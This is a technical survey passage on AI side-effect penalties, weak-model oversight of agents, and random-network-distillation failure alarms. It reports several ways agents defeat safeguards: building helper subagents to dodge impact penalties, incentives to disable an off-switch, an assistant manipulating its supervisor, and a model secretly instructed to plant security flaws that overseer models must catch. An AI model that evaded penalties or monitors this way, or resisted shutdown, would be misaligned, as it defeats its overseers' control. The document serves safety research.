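### Harm that comes later

In the off-switch example, the one-step penalty was 1 when it should have been 250. The only auxiliary goal there pays 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, Turner and colleagues value disabling the switch now at 1/(1 − γ) = 250 and waiting one step first at γ/(1 − γ) = 249, and the penalty is the difference. (With the reward function exactly as they define it, the agent also earns 1 while it waits, so the penalty would be zero.)

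Simulating several steps of inaction after each choice restores the full penalty only if the simulation runs past the shutdown. If it stops before then, the idle agent can still disable the switch, and the penalty almost vanishes.

Simulated inaction can also make safe actions look dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jumping robot that can't prepare for its landing because the simulation has it do nothing. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead.

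Sometimes the simulation correctly predicts a harm but doesn't prevent it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because in the simulation it then does nothing and the door stays open. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase anyway, so it has no reason to close the door.

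Daniel Filan's *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* describes a worse case, in which an agent has nearly finished a nuclear power plant but has not added the safety features. If the agent stops work, the plant will soon start and leak radiation. A step-by-step comparison therefore treats the leak as normal and adding the safety features as a change.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the present with a world where the agent never acted. The door is shut in that world, so the agent has a reason to close it. But with this comparison, the agent again rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back.

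One way to prevent an agent from undoing the effects of its task is to keep rewarding it for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and that many tasks have no clear point of completion. They would rather use a causal model of the environment to identify which changes follow from completing the task, and prevent the agent from undoing those changes while leaving it free to undo others. This depends on having such a model, and they leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

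### Stopping other people's changes

Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for staying able to do a future task, rather than penalising changes directly. The future task is to reach a goal state drawn at random from all possible states. As with reachability, a task that takes N steps is worth γᴺ.

On its own, this reward encourages the agent to stop the world from changing. Suppose the world will move permanently from state x₀ to state x₁ unless the agent prevents it. Preventing the change keeps both states reachable. With γ = 0.99, this earns the agent more reward unless x₁ is at least 100 times as likely as x₀ to be the future goal. In the sushi restaurant described earlier, an agent with this reward took the dish away from the customer.

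To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues filter the future tasks with a *baseline policy*, which describes what happens by default:

1. After the agent has acted for some number of steps, simulate a reference agent that followed the baseline policy for the same time, usually by doing nothing.
2. Draw a future task. Let N be the number of steps the real agent needs to complete it, and N′ the number the reference agent needs.
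3. Reward the real agent with γ to the power of N or N′, whichever is larger.

If the customer eats the sushi by default, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gets no reward for that task and has no reason to take the dish. Tasks that need a vase still count if the vase would have survived by default, so breaking it lowers the reward. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment no policy earns more of this reward than the baseline policy.

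In their gridworlds, an agent with exact values and ten sampled future tasks left the sushi alone and avoided the side effects in all three environments where they could compute those values. An agent that estimated the values with a neural network was less reliable. It interfered with the sushi 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 without the filter, but in the hardest environment it still caused an average of 1.04 of the three possible side effects.

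The filter also removes tasks that deserve protection. As Lindner and colleagues point out, doing nothing while driving on a motorway leads to a crash. The reference agent would crash, so the filter would remove every task that needs an intact car, and the real agent would lose none of this reward by crashing too. In many environments, it is unclear what "doing nothing" means.

A baseline also doesn't prevent every kind of interference. Filan imagines an assistant that expects its supervisor to ask for something drastic tomorrow and manipulates the supervisor tonight into asking for something harmless instead. Filan thought every published method, in its default form, would fail this test, though later comments on the post suggest that step-by-step comparisons might pass.

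### Grave harms and trivial ones

Random goals measure how many options an action removes, which can be very different from how much people care about those options. Suppose a robot can stand at any of ten workbenches and can permanently poison a clean well. If each combination of bench and well state (clean or poisoned) has an independent uniform reward, the robot starts with 20 options, and poisoning the well leaves it with ten. Ignoring travel time, its average attainable utility is k/(k + 1) for k options, so it falls from 0.952 to 0.909.

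The numbers would be the same if the well were a lamp that the robot could jam permanently on. Locking itself out of eight benches would leave the robot four options and lower the average to 0.8, a drop three and a half times as large as the one from poisoning the well. If the rewards depended only on where the robot stands, poisoning the well would not lower the average at all.

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the agent's reward rises with production speed and falls with the mass of waste it releases. The agent may therefore choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight λ doesn't solve this, since a high λ leads the agent to shut the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of toxic waste. The same penalty would discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could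 do so without slowing production.

In chaotic systems, random goals can fail to register even enormous harms. Filan compares an agent that cools a data centre in the normal way with one that does it by starting an ice age. Almost any action eventually changes the weather, so both agents end up moving nearly every air molecule. A penalty on moved molecules would be huge for both, so it would not single out the ice age. A penalty based on random goals would not single it out either if each detailed state of the world had an independent random reward. That penalty would be tiny for both agents, because each action would replace one astronomically large set of options with another, and the best option in either set would have close to the maximum reward.

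A coarser description of the world, such as average temperatures, would distinguish ordinary cooling from an ice age, but somebody has to choose that description. Another proposal is to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted futures. Tomorrow's exact weather is uncertain with or without the agent, so ordinary cooling would hardly change those probabilities, while an ice age would change them a lot. Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that did this.

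The most direct fix is to choose auxiliary goals that people care about. Turner and colleagues suggest first training a factory robot to handle vases, clean, and make widgets, then using those tasks as its auxiliary goals. This gives up the advantage of random goals, because the designer again has to think of everything that matters.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest asking the designer for feedback when the penalty is large. The random goals would then only need to detect a large change, and a person could judge whether it was bad. This could stop the chemical plant from avoiding harmless waste, but it wouldn't help with harms that produce only a small penalty.

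### Other people's options

An agent can keep all its own options while taking away someone else's. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a gridworld where agents make boxes in a factory that has only one key. If the first agent leaves with the key, the next one can't get in. AUP would miss this harm, because leaving ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, with or without the key.

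Their remedy is to add other agents' prospects to the first agent's reward. When it finishes in state s, it receives an extra

γ · α₂ · Σ P(V)V(s),

where each V is a value function that someone else might have, P(V) is its probability, and the *caring coefficient* α₂ sets how much others count. One variation uses only the worst-off possibility. Another gives no credit for leaving others better off than they were at the start, so it discourages harm without rewarding help.

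In a version where two agents work at the same time, the first agent's best behaviour depended on α₂:

| α₂ | What the first agent does | Its reward | The other agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. An agent that cares too much about one party can also hurt another. In a different example, an agent with a coefficient of 10 for a garden's owner gives up 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

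The method needs a realistic distribution of other people's value functions, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to compute one. Different people's rewards may also be on different scales. An agent that expects its effects on others to count against it might avoid ever finishing its task.

The formula would also work with random goals, as long as the value functions described what the other agent is *able* to do. Without the key, that agent could not pursue any goal inside the factory, so losing the key would lower the value it could achieve on many random goals. A designer would then need to know what other people can do, but not what they want. The experiments used the second agent's real task, so they don't show how well random goals would work.

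### Harm far away

Discounting makes distant harms look small. In Krakovna and colleagues' method with γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away is worth 0.90 and one 500 steps away is worth 0.007. The agent therefore loses less than a hundredth as much by destroying the distant goal as by destroying the near one. Raising γ to 0.996 increases the distant goal's value to 0.13, though values become harder to learn as γ approaches 1.

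*Deducing Impact*, a post on Turner's blog about why some events feel like a big deal, includes a drawing of the Sun exploding and ravaging the Earth, and another of an alien relaxing while a distant star explodes. An agent whose penalty is calculated from its own position is like the alien, so the penalty can miss the distant explosion even if people live near the star. The value functions in *Be Considerate* could partly correct this because they can describe agents that start from other places.

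### Building a helper

A capable agent might also avoid the penalty on purpose. Armstrong (2020) points out in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that AUP measures what the agent itself could do, so it can miss what a machine built by the agent could do.

Suppose the auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and γ = 0.9. An agent eight steps away has an attainable utility of 0.9⁸ = 0.43. Walking up to the button would raise this to 0.9, for a penalty of 0.47 relative to never having moved. If the agent instead stays where it is and sends a helper past the button, its attainable utility doesn't change, so the penalty is zero. This holds only if the helper would not press the button on the agent's orders. Otherwise, the agent could achieve the auxiliary goal through the helper.

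The simplest step-by-step comparison gives the agent even more freedom. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero, so the agent can build a helper, stop acting, and let the helper do everything else. Only building the helper could incur a penalty, and Armstrong shows how to avoid that too. The agent programs the helper to stand still for two turns and then do whatever serves the agent's task. Switching the helper on incurs no penalty because the agent could still reach the button as quickly as before.

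Simulating several steps of inaction, as full AUP does, partly limits the helper. But the agent can still use the helper to gain power that it would be penalized for gaining itself. Penalties for *losing* abilities are harder to evade this way. For instance, if the agent gives its only pair of legs to the helper, it can no longer reach the button and is penalized. Armstrong therefore concludes that helpers mostly defeat AUP's limit on gaining power, but not the protection that relative reachability gives to existing options.

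The agent may not need a helper, because it can also lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions. For example, if it makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can pass close to the button without becoming more able to reach it.

One commenter on Armstrong's post compares the problem to deciding who is to blame when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on many things, including Carl's age, so the commenter expects a robust measure to need specific knowledge of its environment. Another commenter replies that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction. But success in SafeLife doesn't answer Armstrong's argument, because the agents there could not design and build other agents.

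Turner proposed dropping the separate auxiliary goals and penalising the agent for becoming better at its main task. An agent would have little reason to damage its ability to do that task to avoid the penalty. But Turner accepted that a helper could still exploit the fact that doing nothing incurs no penalty. Using many auxiliary goals would make this harder, since the helper would have to keep the agent's prospects steady for all of them. Armstrong expects that a sufficiently intelligent agent could manage this.

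### Replacing goals with scores

The version of AUP that Overman and Bayati propose is called Calibrated Collective Oversight. Its *overseers* can be any functions that give an action a number, and it works as follows:

1. The agent lists some possible actions and rates the usefulness U of each. The list includes a baseline action a₀, which the method assumes is harmless.
2. Each overseer i gives every action a score qᵢ. The penalty is Δ(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.
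3. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ.
4. Someone observes the resulting harm ℓ, between 0 and 1, and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the acceptable average harm and η is a step size.

So λ rises after a harmful action and falls slowly after harmless ones. After n actions, it has changed in total by η times the difference between the total harm and nα. Let λ̄ be a level above which the agent always chooses the baseline. Harm stops at that level, so λ can never rise more than η above it. If λ starts at λ₀, this gives

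average harm ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/n.

For example, with λ̄ = 3, λ₀ = 0, η = 0.3 and n = 300 actions, the average harm is at most 3.7 percentage points above the target. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. If the harm takes up to D steps to become known, the bound rises by D/n.

Overman and Bayati tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the low-effort patch was the baseline. In about half the cases, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project.

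| Method | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of flawed patches close to its target or below it, but the scores added little. Choosing at random between the high-effort patch and the baseline, without the scores, could also have solved about 13.5% of the problems with 5.0% flawed patches, or about 18.5% with 21.0% flawed patches. The overseers therefore improved on random choice by only about one percentage point, or two to four problems out of 300. If they had identified every flaw, the agent could have used the clean high-effort patches and solved roughly 20% without accepting any flawed ones.

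The method did better in a text-based adventure game with ethical choices. With a target of 15%, it reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the average reward was 55.5, compared with 54.0 without a penalty. In this game, the overseers scored actions for specific concerns, such as harm, honesty and fairness.

These scores draw on prior information, since the overseers are language models that have instructions on what to look for and already encode a great deal about software flaws and human ethics. But the guarantee doesn't depend on that information. It requires only that every action except the baseline has a penalty above zero, and random scores would almost always meet this condition. Information about what people value enters the guarantee through the observed harm ℓ and the choice of a harmless baseline. Better scores let the agent do more useful work at the same rate of harm, because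 they raise the penalty for harmful actions more than for harmless ones.

This makes the method less vulnerable to some of AUP's failures. If someone reports a poisoned well or a missing key as harm, λ rises even if the agent's own options are unchanged. But the feedback comes after the action and the guarantee covers only the average, so Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An agent that built a dangerous helper with its first action could still satisfy the bound by choosing the harmless baseline from then on.

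## Can a random network warn that an input is unfamiliar?

Random network distillation (RND) can help a system check whether a situation is unfamiliar before it acts, because RND's prediction error tends to be larger on inputs unlike those it trained on. This check matters when an action could do irreversible harm, since feedback after the action would come too late. Exploring agents treat a large error as a reward, but a cautious agent can use it as a reason to slow down, ask a person or stop.

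### Setting the threshold

RND's error has no natural scale, so the developer has to decide how large is too large. This takes only familiar data:

1. Train the predictor network on one part of the familiar data.
2. Measure its errors on another part, which it has never seen. Errors on the training data would be too small, and a threshold based on them would cause too many false alarms.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, and set the threshold so that only this fraction of new familiar inputs should exceed it.

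With 999 held-out inputs and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest error. The 999 errors divide the number line into 1,000 gaps, and the error of a new familiar input is equally likely to fall into any of them. Ten gaps lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%. This is a simple case of *conformal prediction*, and it assumes that the new input comes from the same source as the held-out ones.

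Such a threshold causes an average of about 100 false alarms per 10,000 familiar inputs, though anything from 70 to 130 is normal because held-out sets differ by chance. Suppose ten of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the alarm catches nine of them. The operator then gets about 109 alarms, of which only 8% are real. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would leave about one false alarm, but setting it requires at least 9,999 held-out inputs, and the higher threshold may miss more of the ten unfamiliar ones.

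The threshold sets the false-alarm rate at 1% for any score, but the score determines how many unfamiliar inputs the alarm catches. If the developer replaced RND's error with a random number, the alarm would still go off for 1% of familiar inputs, but it would also catch only 1% of unfamiliar ones.

### The dispute in offline reinforcement learning

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. It has to estimate the value of actions missing from the recordings, and some of these estimates will be far too high. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimated one, and it cannot correct the estimate by trying the action.

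Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed subtracting an exploration bonus b(s, a) instead of adding it. Subtracting it from the recorded rewards would do almost nothing, because the recorded actions are familiar and have a bonus near zero. They subtracted it from the value of the next action, a′, which the agent chooses itself. The target for learning values becomes

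r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)].

RND was the obvious choice for b. Rezaeifar and colleagues gave both networks each state and action as one list of numbers. They compared the errors for recorded actions with those for random actions, shuffled actions, and recorded actions with added noise. The errors were similar, so they concluded that RND could not tell familiar actions from unfamiliar ones.

They instead trained an autoencoder to reconstruct each action given the state, and used its error as the penalty. On D4RL, a benchmark where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, their agent averaged 50.3 on 12 locomotion datasets and 42.6 on 12 robot-hand datasets. CQL, an established method, averaged 52.3 and 40.3.

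Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* and got the opposite result. Their RND separated recorded actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that its predictor had two fewer layers than the target, so it may have been too small to learn even the familiar actions. The earlier paper did not list its final settings, so this explanation is uncertain.

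An agent with this RND penalty still scored below CQL. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the rewards and trained the agent only to minimise the penalty, which should have taught it to copy the recorded actions. The penalty stayed well above its level for those actions, and the agent's own actions sometimes moved further from them. RND could distinguish familiar actions from unfamiliar ones, but gradient descent on the penalty could not find the familiar ones.

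Their repair changed how the state enters the target network. The network receives the action, and the state rescales and shifts the network's internal signals h to give c(s)·h + d(s), a technique called *feature-wise linear modulation*, or FiLM. In a toy problem with four states, the familiar actions for each state lay in a different corner of a square. With FiLM, the downhill directions pointed to the right corner from the whole square, whereas with joined inputs they were noisy and did so only from close by. They also changed the predictor to one that multiplies state and action features together.

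The table compares the repaired method, SAC-RND, with CQL and three methods that use ensembles. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze.

| Method | Ensemble | Locomotion, 18 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC-RND | None | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| CQL | None | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| EDAC | Up to 50 networks | 85.2 | Not reported |
| RORL | Up to 20 networks | 85.7 | 65.2 |
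| MSG | Yes | Not reported | 83.6 |

RORL's locomotion average leaves out three datasets. On the 15 reported for both methods, SAC-RND averages 82.3, so it trails RORL by slightly more than the table suggests. These figures are not comparable with the 50.3 reported by Rezaeifar and colleagues, who used a different set of tasks.

Later results support the repair more strongly on locomotion than in the mazes. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, replaced the single random target with a distribution of random networks because they found RND's bonus inconsistent. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* lists averages over ten runs. SAC-RND scores 82.5 on locomotion and 61.0 in AntMaze, the method of Yang and colleagues scores 85.9 and 76.0, and the paper's own target, which has adjustable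 bandwidth, scores 87.8 and 76.6. ReBRAC, which penalises distance from the recorded actions without a random network, scores 81.4 and 76.9.

Part of the new method's lead may come from tuning, since its bandwidth and penalty weight were chosen separately for each dataset. The benchmarks also measure agent performance, which is only indirect evidence of how well the method detects unfamiliar inputs. Detection requires a signal that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but nothing has to be optimized by following that signal's gradient.

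### Detecting failures in robots

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on robots that had learned by imitating people. A single policy for putting a square on a peg failed in six ways, such as dropping the square early or leaving it tilted. Since nobody can collect examples of every failure, the researchers trained their detectors only on successful demonstrations.

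A robot checks its situation many times during a task. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm in 63% of successful runs. Xu and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole runs. They averaged the score at each moment over one group of successful runs, found the largest deviation from this average in each run of a second group, and set a band around the average wide enough to contain 95% of those deviations. The threshold follows the average, so it can be higher during steps where scores are normally high. This matters because uncertainty can peak at different points in different tasks. In *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), a chemistry robot's uncertainty peaked during the grasp when it lifted a vial, but near the end when it inserted one.

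Xu and colleagues compared RND with several other scores, including a density model called logpZO. That model learns to turn familiar observations into Gaussian noise, so an observation that ends up far from the centre is probably unfamiliar. They used two measures of accuracy on four simulated tasks, each with and without a sudden camera shift, which gave 16 comparisons. RND was among the top three in 10 and the best in 2, while logpZO was among the top three in 11 and the best in at least 9. In 12 comparisons on real robots, RND was among the top three in 8 but never the best, and logpZO was the best in 7. RND was also slower to detect failures, though it usually did so before a successful run would have ended.

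Even the best score in each simulated setting averaged only about 76% *balanced accuracy*. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. If false alarms had stayed at the intended 5%, 76% would mean catching 57% of failures.

Xu and colleagues left out ensembles because they require a lot of compute and because RND had outperformed them in earlier work. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares a policy ensemble, RND and logpZO using the same training data, test runs and calibration procedure.

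### Unfamiliar but safe, familiar but dangerous

In one of the real tasks, Xu and colleagues gave a green towel to a robot that had trained to wipe up spills with white and grey ones. One of the two policies still succeeded in 76% of runs. But in new conditions like this, most detectors calibrated on the usual set-up flagged most runs, including successful ones. Some of those successes were slow or jerky, so Xu and colleagues suggest that they might count as failures. Recalibrating on successful runs in the new conditions helped, but developers can do this only for changes they anticipate.

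Failures also happen in familiar conditions. In the hardest simulated task, assembling a frame, 23% of runs failed with nothing unusual about the set-up. An alarm can catch such a failure if it produces an unfamiliar scene, such as a tool on the floor. It is less likely to catch a slightly crooked part, and it would not flag kinds of accidents that were common in the training data.

In the infinite-width limit that Zanger and colleagues studied, where RND is equivalent to an ensemble, the ensemble's variance depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. Neither method can therefore detect that the system has learned the wrong response to a familiar input.

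Some newer detectors also use the robot's proposed actions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines RND with the entropy of those actions, which is high when the robot might do many different things. If an alarm required both scores to be high, a green towel that raised only the RND score would not stop the robot. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead makes small changes to the model's weights and measures how much the model's actions change.

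### The architecture decides which differences count

A predictor that copies its target too well can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. In an example from *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, the familiar data lay on a ring, but ordinary RND still gave low errors in the empty middle.

A target that varies more can fix this, but it can also make harmless noise look new. Suppose an observation contains q irrelevant readings, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For a target with bandwidth α, two observations of the same situation have an average similarity of

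(1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−q/2).

With 100 such readings and σ = 0.1, this is 0.37 for a bandwidth of 1 and less than one millionth for a bandwidth of 0.25. At the smaller bandwidth, the target would treat every frame as unrelated to the last even if the robot stood still. A larger bandwidth hides the noise but may also hide differences that matter. The paper suggests using a separate bandwidth for each kind of reading, but someone must know which readings matter to do this.

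Xu and colleagues saw a similar problem in trained detectors, which sometimes relied on whether the gripper was open or closed and made little use of the camera images.

The rule that turns features into a score also matters. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) replaced the trained networks in six visual detectors with untrained ones. AUROC, the chance that a faulty image scores higher than a normal one, ranged from 61% to 80% across the detectors. For the paper's own method, accounting for how the random features vary together raised AUROC by 19 points over plain distance.

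### When the agent changes its own data

The 1% guarantee, like the equivalence with ensembles, holds only if the data don't change. Suppose the errors on familiar inputs follow a bell curve, and a gradual change in lighting or in the agent's behaviour raises them all by one standard deviation. The rate of false alarms then rises from 1% to about 9%.

If the developer keeps training the predictor on new data, the warning fades as a situation repeats, whether or not the situation is safe. A robot that keeps passing close to a ledge will eventually get no warning about it. One way to avoid this is to add new situations to the training data only after a person has checked them.

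### What to measure before relying on the alarm

A developer should first measure false alarms on familiar data collected later than the calibration data, and count them per run or per day as well as per input. The developer should separately test what share of dangerous situations the alarm catches at the threshold the system will use. A measure that averages over all thresholds, such as AUROC, can be misleading. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) lists eight detectors of unfamiliar images whose AUROCs averaged between 77% and 81%, but whose false positive rates averaged between 76% and 82%.

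As the paper's title suggests, if all the familiar test images come from one collection and all the unfamiliar ones from another, a detector can also do well by recognising the collection. The tests should therefore include familiar objects captured by new cameras, new hazards captured by the old cameras, and failures that look ordinary.

A good test would also redraw the random target several times and compare RND with an ensemble, a density model and the distance to the nearest training example on the same runs. If RND detects unfamiliar inputs no better than that distance does, the random network adds nothing.

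The response to the alarm also needs testing, because stopping can be dangerous, as on a motorway. *SAFE-CHEM* counts safety incidents, such as dropping an object or tilting it by more than 45 degrees, separately from completed tasks. In the insertion task, performance fell significantly when the ensemble grew from 10 to 15 policies, apparently because the robot moved so cautiously that it ran out of time.

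Finally, the tests must contain enough failures. To show with 95% confidence that an alarm misses fewer than 1% of one kind of failure, a developer needs about 300 independent examples of it with no misses. Xu and colleagues ran at most 50 trials in each real-robot setting, and many of those succeeded.
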